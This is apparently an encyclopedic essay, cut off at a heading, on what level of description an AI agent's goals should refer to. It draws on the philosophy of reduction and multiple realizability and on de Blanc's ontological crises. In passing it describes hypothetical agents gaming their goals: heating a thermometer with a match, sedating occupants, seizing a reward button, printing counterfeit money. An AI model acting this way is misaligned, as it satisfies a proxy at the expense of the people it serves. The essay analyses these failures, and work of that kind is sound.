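# Choosing the level of description at which an agent's goals are defined

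## What it means for a goal to refer to one level of description

The goal "keep the room warm" can refer to several different things, because the same room at the same moment can be correctly described as molecules moving at various speeds, as a volume of air at 21 °C, or as a place where two people sit comfortably without coats. Each description belongs to a different *level of description*, which is a vocabulary and degree of detail for describing a situation. Choosing the level for a goal is a problem in philosophy, decision theory and the design of artificial intelligence (AI). People rarely notice the problem when they ask each other to turn up the heating, but a designer has to connect the goal to something definite inside a machine, and the machine may later learn to describe the room in terms the designer never considered.

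Levels differ in how much detail they keep. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how levels relate, uses "microscopic" and "macroscopic" to label descriptions, not physical sizes. A description of one person's comfort is higher-level than a description of the motion of all the air in a building, even though the person is much smaller.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. An agent chooses its actions by predicting their effects with a *world model*, its internal representation of its surroundings. The things and properties in a world model make up its *ontology*. A *multi-level world model* describes the same thing at several levels and moves between them. For example, it may describe a room as molecules, as air at some temperature and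 as a setting for people. Theorists usually express a goal as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. To *anchor* a goal at a level is to define it in terms of the things that level describes.

Much of an agent's world model consists of *latent variables*, quantities that the agent infers rather than observes. For example, an agent can infer the air temperature from the number on a thermometer. According to *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, most of what people care about is latent. People can value the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. People can even value the happiness of ghosts, though that variable in their world model probably corresponds to nothing in the world.

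### A room with four molecules

Suppose the room contains four molecules, each either fast or slow, and call it warm when at least three are fast. Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements, five are warm (one with all four fast and four with exactly three fast) and 11 are cold. If an agent's goal is the single arrangement with all four fast, it counts the other four warm arrangements as failures and keeps heating a room that is already warm. The mismatch is far worse in larger rooms. With 20 molecules and the same three-quarters threshold, 21,700 arrangements are warm, and a goal that specifies exactly one of them excludes the other 21,699.

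Sorting the 16 arrangements into "warm" and "cold" is a *coarse-graining*, a grouping of detailed states into fewer, less detailed ones. The five warm arrangements illustrate *multiple realizability*, which means that different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. The sentence "the room is warm when at least three molecules are fast" is a *bridge law*, a statement linking a term of one theory to a term of a more basic theory. Such laws have long figured in debates over whether one science reduces to another. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) describes the general construction, in which the set of detailed states is divided into classes and a function σ sends each state to its class. Here σ sends fast-fast-fast-slow to warm and fast-fast-slow-slow to cold.

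Someone has to choose how to group arrangements into classes. If the threshold for "warm" were two fast molecules instead of three, 11 arrangements would count as warm. Grouping the states of a gas causes little controversy. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) contrasts it with chemical bonding, where rival schemes divide the same electron density differently and so give different chemical descriptions of one quantum state. The meaning of a goal about bonds would depend on which scheme its author had in mind.

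Grouping also throws away information that an agent may need. Suppose molecule 1 sits by a cold window and turns slow at every tick of a clock, while the others keep their speeds. The molecules' speeds determine whether the room will be warm after the next tick, but an agent that knows only that the room is warm now cannot tell, because two of the five warm arrangements stay warm and three turn cold. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* notes that coarse-graining does not in general preserve determinism. So a goal may belong at the level of warmth even when good forecasts require information about the molecules.

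### Four anchors for one goal

An author who insists on defining the goal in terms of molecules can fix the mistake above by listing all five warm arrangements. The list matches "warm" in every case as long as the agent keeps its model of the room. But suppose the agent discovers a fifth molecule. The list could now be read as "at least three fast", which covers 16 of the 32 arrangements, or as "at least three quarters fast", which covers six. These readings were equivalent in the old model, but they now disagree about ten arrangements. *Rebinding* is working out what an old goal refers to in a new world model, and here the old goal gives no reason to prefer either reading.

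de Blanc describes a harder case. An agent schooled in classical physics has the task of holding a region at a set temperature, which its programmer specified through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in its ontology at all. This is an *ontological crisis*: the goal refers to things that the new world model no longer contains. An imagined machine whose goal is to make diamonds runs into the same trouble.

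An agent whose goal is defined by temperature can ignore individual molecules, but keeping the air at 23 °C does not guarantee that anyone feels warm. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, an essay on when an internal variable stands for something in the world, points out that fever, chills or a recent walk from a cold place into a hot one distorts a person's sense of heat. An agent with a temperature goal would hold the air at 23 °C around a shivering patient and count that as success. The essay treats the feeling of heat as the original notion and temperature as a narrow, precise extension of it. On that account, the agent meets its target for the derived quantity while the patient still feels cold.

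If the goal is the occupants' comfort, the agent has a reason to respond to the patient. It can also cheat in a new way, by altering the occupants instead of the room. For example, it might give them a strong sedative when the room is cold. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that makes people care only about using it. An agent that correctly locates value in human preferences could still have a motive to hand out the drug, because those preferences would then be easy to satisfy.

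A goal defined by the thermometer reading is the easiest to build and the easiest to abuse, because the agent can hold a match to the thermometer. *Locality of goals*, an essay on how far from a system one must look to check its goal, contrasts "my sensor reaches the number 23" with keeping the room at 23 °C. One can check the sensor goal by looking only at the device. The essay borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism attached to other inputs and outputs will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

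Designers who train an agent by reward face the same gap. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a designer who wants an apricot on a plate. A human observer presses a reward button when they see one. The AI could make a cheap fake apricot, seize the button, change how the button affects the AI's senses, or take over the reward signal directly.

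An agent can have a goal about the temperature of a room even though it can only check its inputs, internal state and outputs. Because of this limit, a commenter on *Locality of goals* doubted that the contrast between such a goal and a goal about the thermometer reading means much. But an agent can use the reading as evidence without having it as its goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines utility in two steps: the agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from that model. Such an agent reads the thermometer to find out about the air. It predicts that heating the thermometer with a match would raise the reading but leave the air cold, so it gives that plan low utility.

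Hibbard supports the proposal with two simple examples but gives no general proof. The proposal also reintroduces the problem of levels, because the designer must specify the goal before the agent has learned the model it will match the specification against. If nothing in the learned model fits, the agent fails or keeps searching.

### Why supervenience does not choose the level

One might reply that the molecules fix everything else about the room, so a goal about molecules must be the fundamental one. The premise is a claim of supervenience. Higher-level properties *supervene* on lower-level ones when the higher-level properties cannot differ unless the lower-level ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to every molecule of pigment. The copy must share the original's shape, weight and arrangement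 of colours, because these supervene on the painting's microphysical properties, but it need not share the original's price. Many philosophers extend the idea to value. The starting thesis of the encyclopedia's *Supervenience in Ethics* is that no two actions or states of affairs can differ ethically without some natural difference between them.

The dependence between levels usually runs one way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) states, in a discussion of minds and machines, that fixing the lower level fixes the higher, while a physical change need not bring a mental one. The four-molecule room can't go from warm to cold unless some molecule changes speed, but it stays warm whichever single molecule is slow.

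On ordinary physicalist assumptions, all four anchors, including the reading on a thermometer with a match under it, supervene on the complete physical state of the air, the occupants and the thermometer together. Because supervenience holds equally for all four, it cannot be used to choose among them. It does ensure that some set of physical states matches "the occupants are comfortable" exactly, but it does not specify that set, which would have to cover every possible body and brain, or explain why those states belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a supervenience claim amounts to covariation, and guarantees neither reduction nor explanation.

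The anchors also cannot all be ranked in a single order from low to high. Two rooms at 21 °C can differ in comfort because one occupant has a fever, so air temperature alone does not determine comfort. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the online version of a chapter of *Embedded Agency*, gives a social example in which one model may group people into families, another into organisations and another into ideologies, with none of these strictly higher than the rest.

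A more selective test is whether the higher-level variable is a *natural latent*, meaning a latent variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover from each part alone. Temperature in an ordinary room comes close, since samples of air from either side have nearly the same temperature. Warmth in the four-molecule room meets neither condition. An observer can't recover it from one molecule, because if all 16 arrangements are equally likely, learning that molecule 1 is fast raises the chance of warmth only from 5/16 to 1/2. Warmth also doesn't make the molecules independent, because in a warm room, finding one slow molecule proves that the other three are fast.

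Such variables are attractive for defining goals because, according to *Natural Latents* (2025), agents with different world models can in principle translate them, though the agents still have to work out which words refer to which parts of the world. But the usual examples are easy. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 essay by a reader of this research, criticizes the research for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees and very rarely discussing friendship or goodness. Most human goals look more like comfort, which is a harder case than a gas.

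### Value, wording and planning

Disputes about the right level often confuse what is valuable, the terms in which the goal is written or taught, and the level at which the agent plans. In the room example, all three may differ. The occupants' health and comfort could be what matters, while the instruction is "23 °C", because a number is easy to check, and the plan is to open a valve and shut a window. A landlord can write "23 °C" into a lease without valuing the temperature for its own sake, and a heating engineer can plan in terms of valves without valuing them.

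*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on fitting AI systems to human values, found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The review treats values as the most general of the three and says that people form goals from them in a particular context. It adds that someone auditing a goal may be unable to see which values led to it. A temperature goal of 23 °C, for example, might reflect concern for a patient or for a piano.

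Teaching a goal by example adds an ambiguity that a written goal may not have. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* gives the example of a neural network that learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs. In those pictures "cat" and "black" are synonyms, and asking which one the network has learned has no real meaning until it is shown a white cat. Likewise, if the thermometer reading matches the room's temperature throughout training, the training alone cannot show whether the agent's goal concerns the air or the reading.

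An agent that divides a plan into subgoals can lose the link between a subgoal and the goal it serves. Demski and Garrabrant describe a house-building agent that assigns the stairs to a subsystem. The subsystem should pursue stairs only in the context of houses, but it can't include the whole house-building goal, because the agent divided the problem to make it smaller. An agent that plans in terms of valves and boilers needs a similar link back to warmth. But planning at that level doesn't show whether warmth, or comfort, was the right goal.

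### The statement of the problem in *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, informally surveyed the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Standard theory treats the agent like the player of a video game, who is separate from the game and can hold all of it in mind. An agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, so it needs high-level models that contain objects such as tables and chairs. This is like having several probabilistic networks that describe one world at different levels of accuracy. Because its processing power is limited, the agent must work mainly with the less accurate networks and decide when to switch to a better one. Standard probability theory has no good account of how to do this.

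The survey adds that models at different levels "don't line up perfectly" and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, because everyone understands a high-level model to be an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. The room with the cold window has such a contradiction. An agent whose high-level model contains the rule "warm rooms stay warm" will be wrong in three of the five warm cases, and the agent can't tell from the rule which three.

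Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, and that this is why people keep their values when their knowledge of the low level shifts radically. For example, people still wanted warm rooms after the discovery of quantum mechanics. The suggestion is plausible, but the survey makes it only in passing, and de Blanc's example complicates it. His agent's goal also concerns temperature, a high-level quantity, but the agent still falls into crisis because its programmer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Evidently, an agent needs both a high-level word and a way of applying it that doesn't depend on the lower level, as people could tell warm from cold before they knew about molecules. Even then, the goal is protected only against changes in the low-level model. In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant say they would also like to know what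 happens to values if the high level radically shifts, but they don't pursue the question.

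## Reduction and multiple realizability in the philosophy of science

Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued about whether sciences such as psychology and economics need their own vocabulary or whether the vocabulary of physics could in principle replace it. The dispute bears on goals because an agent that swaps one world model for another faces much the same problem as a scientist who reduces one theory to another. Both have to work out what the old terms correspond to in the new ones. But the philosophers were asking about explanation and prediction, and some of their conclusions change when the question is what an agent should aim at.

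### Carrying a goal across a bridge law

The standard account of reduction comes from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). On this account, reducing a theory means explaining its laws with another theory, usually one built for a different subject. Reduction is puzzling when the reduced theory has terms that the other lacks. For example, "temperature" is a term in the science of heat but not in mechanics, the theory of moving bodies.

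Nagel works through the derivation of the ideal gas law, pV = kT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and k a constant for a given quantity of gas. He starts with a box of tiny, perfectly elastic molecules that obey Newton's laws, adds a statistical assumption about how their positions and velocities are distributed, and treats pressure as the average push of the molecules on the walls. These assumptions yield pV = 2E/3, where E is the kinetic energy of the molecules. This equation resembles the gas law but does not contain temperature, and further derivation from mechanics alone cannot introduce it. Nagel therefore adds a bridge law, the postulate that 2E/3 = kT, and the gas law follows.

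The same postulate can be used to translate a goal. Suppose an agent's utility function is −|T − 296|, so it loses one unit for every degree the room's temperature differs from 296 kelvin, or about 23 °C. The agent then adopts a model that contains molecules but no temperatures. It can calculate the molecules' average kinetic energy, use the postulate to convert that into a temperature, and apply the original utility function. Its target is now about 6.13 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. Every outcome has the same utility as before, so the agent makes the same choices.

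This translation requires less than philosophers usually ask of a reduction. They have disagreed about whether a bridge law identifies temperature with molecular energy or only correlates the two. The disagreement doesn't matter for a heating system's goal, provided that nothing the agent can do will separate them. This condition is strict, and a thermometer reading fails it because an agent could hold a lit match to the thermometer and raise the reading while barely warming the room.

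The postulate also covers only gases. The radiation inside an evacuated oven has a temperature but no molecules. Nagel describes how people extend the term "temperature" without molecular theory. Someone who understands temperature only through a mercury thermometer would find talk of 15,000 degrees meaningless, because mercury vaporizes a little above 350 °C. A short physics course would resolve the confusion by teaching them that laboratory scientists also read temperature from the electrical resistance of a body or the current in a thermocouple. Defining a goal by the state that all these instruments measure, rather than by the height of a mercury column, keeps the goal applicable at temperatures where mercury vaporizes.

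### Putnam's octopus and Fodor's money

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain is not a kind of brain state. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, quotes his view that showing otherwise would require finding a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever have. Putnam argued that there is no such state.

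Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. Suppose a law of economics states that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. On his account, reducing it requires physical kinds P₁ and P₂, laws that match them to S₁ and S₂, and a physical law leading from P₁ to P₂. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Fodor grants that every exchange of money is a physical event that obeys physics. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. The only physical description that covers them all is a long list joined by "or", and that list is not a kind that appears in any law of physics. So Gresham's law has no counterpart in physics.

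Each item on the first list leads by physical law to some item on the second. Fodor argues that these smaller laws cannot be combined into the missing law, because joining laws with "or" does not make a law. For example, sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and friction causes heat, but it is not a further law of nature that "sunlight on plants or friction" causes "carbohydrates or heat".

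The list would also have to include exchanges that never happen. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history ends and then finds a physical description that fits every exchange of money that took place. The description would still not be a law, because it would not cover the forms of money that people could have invented but didn't.

This part of the argument applies even more strongly to goals than to science, because an agent's actions create cases that are missing from any record of the past. Suppose a designer tells a trading agent to earn money and defines money by the physical makeup of existing coins, banknotes and bank records. The agent would reject a new means of payment as worthless. It would also accept, or print, any counterfeit that fits the description of a banknote.

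A goal need not pick out a proper scientific kind, so Fodor's complaint about the list does not carry over to goals. In his own example, no science has a law about things that someone has transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, so by his standard the property is not a natural kind. Yet a courier can have the goal of getting a parcel within that distance, and can tell whether it has arrived. A utility function can give a high number to any collection of outcomes, however miscellaneous. Even the full list of physical states in which a person is comfortable would serve as a goal, if anyone had the list.

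Fodor's account also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions. Some of the physical states that realize S₁ may lead to states that are not on the list for S₂. This is why the rule "warm rooms stay warm" failed in the room with the cold window. Fodor notes that economists could get rid of the exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no general statements to make about money. An agent that plans in terms of money or warmth also keeps its rules general by accepting exceptions, so it should expect to be wrong in cases that only a finer model could have picked out.

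### Kim's jade

Kim accepts that pain has many physical realizations but argues that Fodor drew the wrong conclusion from it. His example is jade, a name for two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and every one was green. "Jade is green" looks like a well-supported law. Then someone discovers that all the pieces were jadeite. The observations strongly support a law about jadeite, but they are no evidence about nephrite. Kim's explanation is that jade is not *projectible*, which means that finding a property in some instances of it does not give good reason to expect the property in the next.

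Block (1996) gives a medical version of the point in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 patients with arthritis, then it has helped 50,000 people who have arthritis or lupus. If one could generalize from them to everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, which is absurd.

Kim then turns to pain. Suppose it is a law that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the neural states on a list, which has one state for humans, another for reptiles and a third for Martians. If the list is too mixed to support laws, as Fodor holds, then so is pain, and Fodor cannot treat pain as a scientific kind. Kim supports this by arguing that a particular pain can have only the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it, since extra powers would have no source. Science groups things by their causal powers, so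 pains with different realizations belong in different groups. There would then be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, each reducible to the physiology of its own species, but no general science of pain. Kim suspects that reductions are usually local in this way, even where people assume a single general one.

Even if Kim is right, an agent can still have a goal about pain. Kim remarks that there are no scientific theories of jade and that nobody needs any, but collectors still want jade, and most of them would be glad to have both minerals. Likewise, a vet can have the single goal of relieving pain in dogs and lizards, even though pursuing it requires knowing a different pharmacology for each.

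Projectibility matters again when someone has to teach the goal by example. An agent that learns to fetch jade in a quarry where all the jade is jadeite has the same problem as the neural network trained on examples in which every cat was black. The more varied the realizations of a valued thing, the less a learner can infer about the rest from a sample of them.

Block reports that Fodor later answered Kim by distinguishing open lists from closed ones. The list for jade is closed because nothing but jadeite and nephrite could be jade in any possible circumstances. Pain has an open list, since a silicon creature could be in pain even if no such creature ever exists. Block thinks this helps Kim, because an open list is even less likely to support laws than a closed one. But the distinction is useful to someone writing a goal, because a closed list can be written into the specification once,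 while an open one needs a rule for admitting new members. It may be unclear which kind a given list is. Block suggests that if geologists found a new stone with all the surface properties of jade, people might well count it as a third type. A collector's agent would then have to decide whether to buy it.

For pain, Kim does offer something like a rule for deciding whether new cases count. In his view, "pain" may express a shared concept without picking out any single property in nature. The concept would consist mostly of a role: a state with certain causes, such as injury, that produces certain behaviour and other mental states. Anything that plays this role counts as pain. A goal defined by the role would apply to a Martian as soon as it arrived, but it would also commit its author to the view that the role is what matters. Many people would say that pain is bad because it hurts. If a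 machine could play the role without anything hurting, an agent with this goal would spend effort protecting the machine for no reason. Kim mentions the view that what all pains share is that they hurt, but sets it aside because its supporters would reject reduction however this debate turned out, which is not a reason for someone choosing a goal to ignore it.

### How varied the realizations are

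Block doubts the assumption, shared by Putnam, Fodor and Kim, that the realizations of a mental state could be wildly different. He argues that a thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup has, and that the laws of nature may allow only a few ways of providing it. He calls this the Disney Principle, after the Walt Disney films in which teacups think and talk. He also suggests that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas can think, but admits that this is a wild guess. Evolution narrows the range further. Eyes have evolved more than once, and each time they needed a material that let light through without scrambling it. So if unpredictable sharp pains make humans anxious, there is some reason to expect the same of Martians who evolved under similar pressures.

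Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), argue that genuine multiple realization of mental states is much less common than philosophers have supposed. For them, two things count as multiple realizations only if they do the same job in different ways, and the differences matter to the job. Shapiro had earlier explained the idea with corkscrews. A corkscrew with two wings and a waiter's folding lever count, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork.

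Polger and Shapiro apply this standard to experiments on ferrets. Neuroscientists had rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still respond to what they saw. The rerouted region developed some of the organization of ordinary visual cortex, so although the case looks like multiple realization, the ferrets may have been seeing in much the usual way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes doubts about the premise as a relatively recent move by reductionists, who for most of the debate's history had accepted it and disputed the inference.

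If Polger and Shapiro are right, writing a goal about animal pain is easier than Putnam's octopus example suggests, because a modest number of neural descriptions might cover most cases. But their evidence comes mainly from brains that evolved or grew. It is less reassuring about machines, which an agent might build in forms not found in nature. It does not apply to money, contracts or houses, which people make in many different physical forms.

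### Sober's defence of the lower level

Putnam's second argument, published in 1975, concerns a peg and a board with two holes, one square and an inch on each side, the other round and an inch in diameter. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch passes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam explains this by the size and shape of the peg and the holes. A full account of the peg's molecules, he says, would bury this explanation in irrelevant detail, and would be either a terrible explanation or none at all.

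Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, answers that explaining too much is different from not explaining. The peg's colour is irrelevant because it has no causal influence on the result, but its molecules do have an influence. The account in terms of shape is more general and the one in terms of molecules is deeper, and Sober regards the choice between them as a matter of taste.

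Sober is also unpersuaded by Fodor's objection to lists. If each way of realizing a higher-level property P leads by a lower-level law to some way of realizing another, Q, and the lists of realizations are complete, then whatever has P will have Q. Sober sees no reason why the "or" in this derivation should stop it from explaining the higher-level law. Ordinary laws can also be written with "or". For example, to say that water boils above 100 °C is to say that it boils at 101 °C or 102 °C and so on.

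His example from medicine shows what the finer description can add. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two harmful ingredients. To put invented numbers on it, let half of all smokers inhale ingredient A, which gives them a 30% chance of lung cancer, and half inhale ingredient B, which gives them a 10% chance. The statement "smokers have a 20% chance of lung cancer" is then true, but only as an average:

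0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

If manufacturers stop using ingredient A, the figure drops to 10%, even though people smoke as much as before. Higher-level probabilities depend on the mix of realizations, and an agent with enough influence can change that mix. An agent that had only the concept of smoking would not think of removing ingredient A. The example is therefore a good reason to give an agent a detailed world model, but not a reason to define its goal by ingredients, because the point of removing A was to prevent cancer.

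Sober's appeal to taste in choosing between explanations does not carry over to choosing between goals. Someone can accept both explanations of the peg because both are true, but two goals at different levels can require incompatible actions. For example, an agent that wants all four molecules to move fast keeps heating a room that is already warm, even though the goal of a warm room has been met.

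Near the end of the paper, Sober considers a different claim, that higher-level sciences describe patterns which lower-level ones miss. For example, "each is a pineapple or a prime number" is only a joke answer to the question of what pineapples and prime numbers have in common. Sober replies that describing a pattern is different from explaining it, so the claim does not threaten reductionism about explanation. That seems correct, but someone defining a goal needs to describe the outcomes they want, and a list of molecular arrangements is a poor way to do that even if the arrangements explain everything that happens.

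### Causes that are no more specific than they need to be

Loewer (2009) took the title *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question Fodor asked in reply to Kim. So far, the case for higher levels has rested mostly on the failure of lower-level lists. Two other lines of work address what higher-level descriptions are good for.

Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of *proportionality* in *Mental Causation* (1992). It is the idea that a cause should contain enough to produce the effect and no unnecessary detail. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks when her trainer shows her a scarlet triangle. It is better to say that she pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. "Coloured" would be too general, because she would have ignored a blue triangle.

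James Woodward restated the idea in terms of interventions in *Causation in Biology* (2010) and elsewhere. A good description of a cause should show which changes to it would change the effect, and should leave out distinctions that make no difference to the effect. This avoids a difficulty Sober raised about the peg. To show that shape matters and molecules don't, one would want to change the shape while keeping every molecule as it was, which is impossible. Woodward's test only requires comparing two descriptions of the same peg to see which one captures the differences that change the effect. Theorists of causal abstraction have since formalized this kind of comparison mathematically.

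A similar test works for many goals if we replace the effect with what the person setting the goal cares about. "All four molecules fast" is too specific a goal for someone who wants a warm room. "23 °C" is both too narrow and too broad for someone who wants the occupants to be comfortable. It excludes 22 °C, which may be just as pleasant, and includes a 23 °C room with a shivering patient in it.

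The test has two weaknesses. First, its result depends on which alternatives one considers. If Sophie's world contained only scarlet things and blue things, "scarlet" would do as well as "red", and an agent trained in a narrow environment is in a similar position. Second, someone must already have decided what matters. For a decorator who has to match a scarlet curtain, "scarlet" is the right level of detail. Proportionality can therefore correct a badly chosen means or measure, but it cannot determine what someone should want.

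### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett asked when a pattern that someone claims to see is really there. He answered that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. He illustrated this with rectangles of 900 dots, each printed from the same design of five black squares on a white ground, with different amounts of random error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. At an error rate of 1%, a short description of the squares plus an efficient record of the errors would take a little over 70 bits. The errors alone would take about 420 bits at 10% and about 730 at 25%. At 50% they would take all 900, so the description would save nothing and, by Dennett's criterion, there would be no pattern.

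Dennett's other illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Five live cells in a certain arrangement form a "glider", a shape that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that a glider will move 100 cells along the diagonal in 400 steps, without computing the states of the cells in between. The prediction is wrong if the glider hits something on the way, but it takes very little computation.

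The rule of Conway's Game of Life is defined only in terms of cells, yet the goal "keep that glider going" has a clear meaning. A goal defined by the five cells the glider occupied at the start would fail almost immediately, because the glider moves off them. The example suggests defining goals in terms of patterns, where there are any, because an agent can predict patterns with little computation and they outlast the particular parts that make them up.

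Dennett allowed that two people might see different patterns in the same data, one accepting more error in return for a simpler description, without either being mistaken. This is harmless in forecasting, since both can do better than chance, but it is more awkward for goals. If two people draw the boundary of "comfortable" in different places, an agent may have met the goal by one person's definition and failed by the other's, and counting the bits in each description won't settle who is right.

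People also value things that contain no useful pattern. Someone might keep a page of random-looking scribble because a friend drew it shortly before dying. The scribble can't be described in less space than it takes to reproduce it, and it doesn't help predict anything. A scientist has no use for a category like "marks my friend made that afternoon", but an executor who has promised to preserve those marks knows exactly what to do. A goal can therefore be defined using a concept that is useless for prediction. Predictive concepts have a practical advantage, which matters a lot when an agent has to learn the goal from examples or plan far ahead, but very little when the task is as simple as keeping a piece of paper dry.

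### Pärnpuu's ranking of changes in an agent's model

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, brought this literature to bear on agents whose world models change. The thesis argues that the problem of keeping a goal's effect the same through such a change is really several problems. Some come from a change of context, as when the agent moves to a new environment or a different culture. Others come from a change of grain, where the agent describes the same things in more or less detail. Pärnpuu sorts the changes of grain into three types, in rising order of difficulty:

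| Type of change | Example in the thesis | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | The molecular theory of heat | A bridge law |
| Multiple realizability | Pain in different brains; blue eyes from different genes | More observations, or an understanding of both theories |
| Incommensurability | Newton's mechanics to Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |

"Incommensurability" is a term from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that a new general theory may replace the old one's concepts so thoroughly that no logical relation connects the two. Pärnpuu infers that neither bridge laws nor further data will help an agent move from the old theory to the new one in such cases. Pärnpuu is more hopeful about the middle type. For example, an agent might notice that people react to burns in similar ways, although Pärnpuu warns that behaviour is an unreliable guide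 to mental states.

The thesis was right to break the problem up. The ranking is less convincing, because it measures how far apart two theories are, and this is a different matter from how hard it is to keep a goal. Multiple realizability need not cause any difficulty. Suppose the agent's goal is about warmth, and its new model describes the individual molecules. With the function σ from the four-molecule room, which sends each arrangement s to "warm" or "cold", the agent can define

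new utility of s = old utility of σ(s)

and carry on as before. It does not matter that five arrangements count as warm, or five billion. Pärnpuu says that bridge laws no longer work in such cases, which follows Fodor's requirement that a bridge law connect one kind to one kind. A goal has no such requirement. It only needs σ to be correct, including for arrangements that have never come up.

Whether the change adds or removes detail matters more, because removing detail can destroy information that the goal depends on. If an agent's goal is for molecule 1 to be fast, and it switches to a simpler model containing only "warm" and "cold", it can't tell whether it has succeeded, because "warm" covers some arrangements in which molecule 1 is fast and one in which it isn't. The thesis nonetheless treats gains and losses of detail together.

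Some of the supposedly hardest cases are also easy in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* points out that physicists use "reduction" in the opposite sense to philosophers. Physicists say that a newer theory reduces to an older one when its results approach the older theory's in some limit, as relativity's results approach those of Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. Suppose engineers want to keep a spacecraft's mass below 1,000 kg and then learn about relativity, where "mass" can mean either the craft's mass at rest or a quantity that grows with its speed. How much the difference matters depends on what the agent is going to do. At 30 km per second the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, and no engineer would care which one the goal referred to. At 80% of the speed of light, a craft with a rest mass of 1,000 kg has a relativistic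 mass of about 1,667 kg, and the engineers would have to choose.

Pärnpuu anticipates part of this criticism, writing that multiple realizability may be fairly easy or extremely difficult depending on the case, and that most real cases mix several types. But then the middle category covers most of the range of difficulty, and ranking the three categories is little help in judging how hard the problem is for a particular agent. A better guide is whether the agent can apply the old term without relying on the old theory, which de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent could not do. Engineers can do this for the mass of a spacecraft on the ground, since they can weigh it whichever theory of mechanics they accept. Nobody has a comparable way to check for pain in an octopus, let alone in a machine.

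## Does value belong to the parts or to the whole?

An agent may translate all its old terms into its new world model and learn that something it values is made of simpler parts. It still has to decide whether to value the whole as before, judge the parts on their own merits, or stop caring. Philosophers have debated this choice mostly in connection with persons.

### Parfit's argument from below

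In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth, records the state of every cell, and builds an exact copy on Mars. People disagree about whether the traveller has arrived or died. Parfit thinks that anyone who knows what happened to the bodies and minds knows all the facts, and that the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "me".

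Behind this lies the view that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Parfit compares persons to a copse. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learns that they form a copse, has learned something about English but nothing new about the hill. His argument runs as follows:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, such as the continuity of a body, of memories and of character.
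2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
3. So personal identity cannot itself matter.

Parfit tests the argument on a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons can replace the cells with healthy replicas over a hundred operations, each swapping a hundredth of the brain, or they can remove the whole brain and then insert all the replicas. The skull ends up containing the same new cells either way. But if a person survives only as long as their brain does, the patient survives the first procedure, while in the second the patient dies and someone else wakes up. The procedures differ only in the order of removal and insertion. Parfit doubts that anyone would care about this order for its own sake, and concludes that this kind of death does not matter.

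Another of his examples is closer to the problem of writing a goal. In an imaginary community, every birth produces twins, and a child whose sibling dies suffers psychological damage. People come to believe that every child must have a twin. Then some mothers give birth to triplets. Strictly speaking, no triplet has a twin, but none of them suffers the damage. An agent with the goal "every child has a twin" would treat the triplets as a disaster. Examining the facts that the word "twin" summarized shows that the goal should have been "every child has at least one sibling".

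### Johnston's reply

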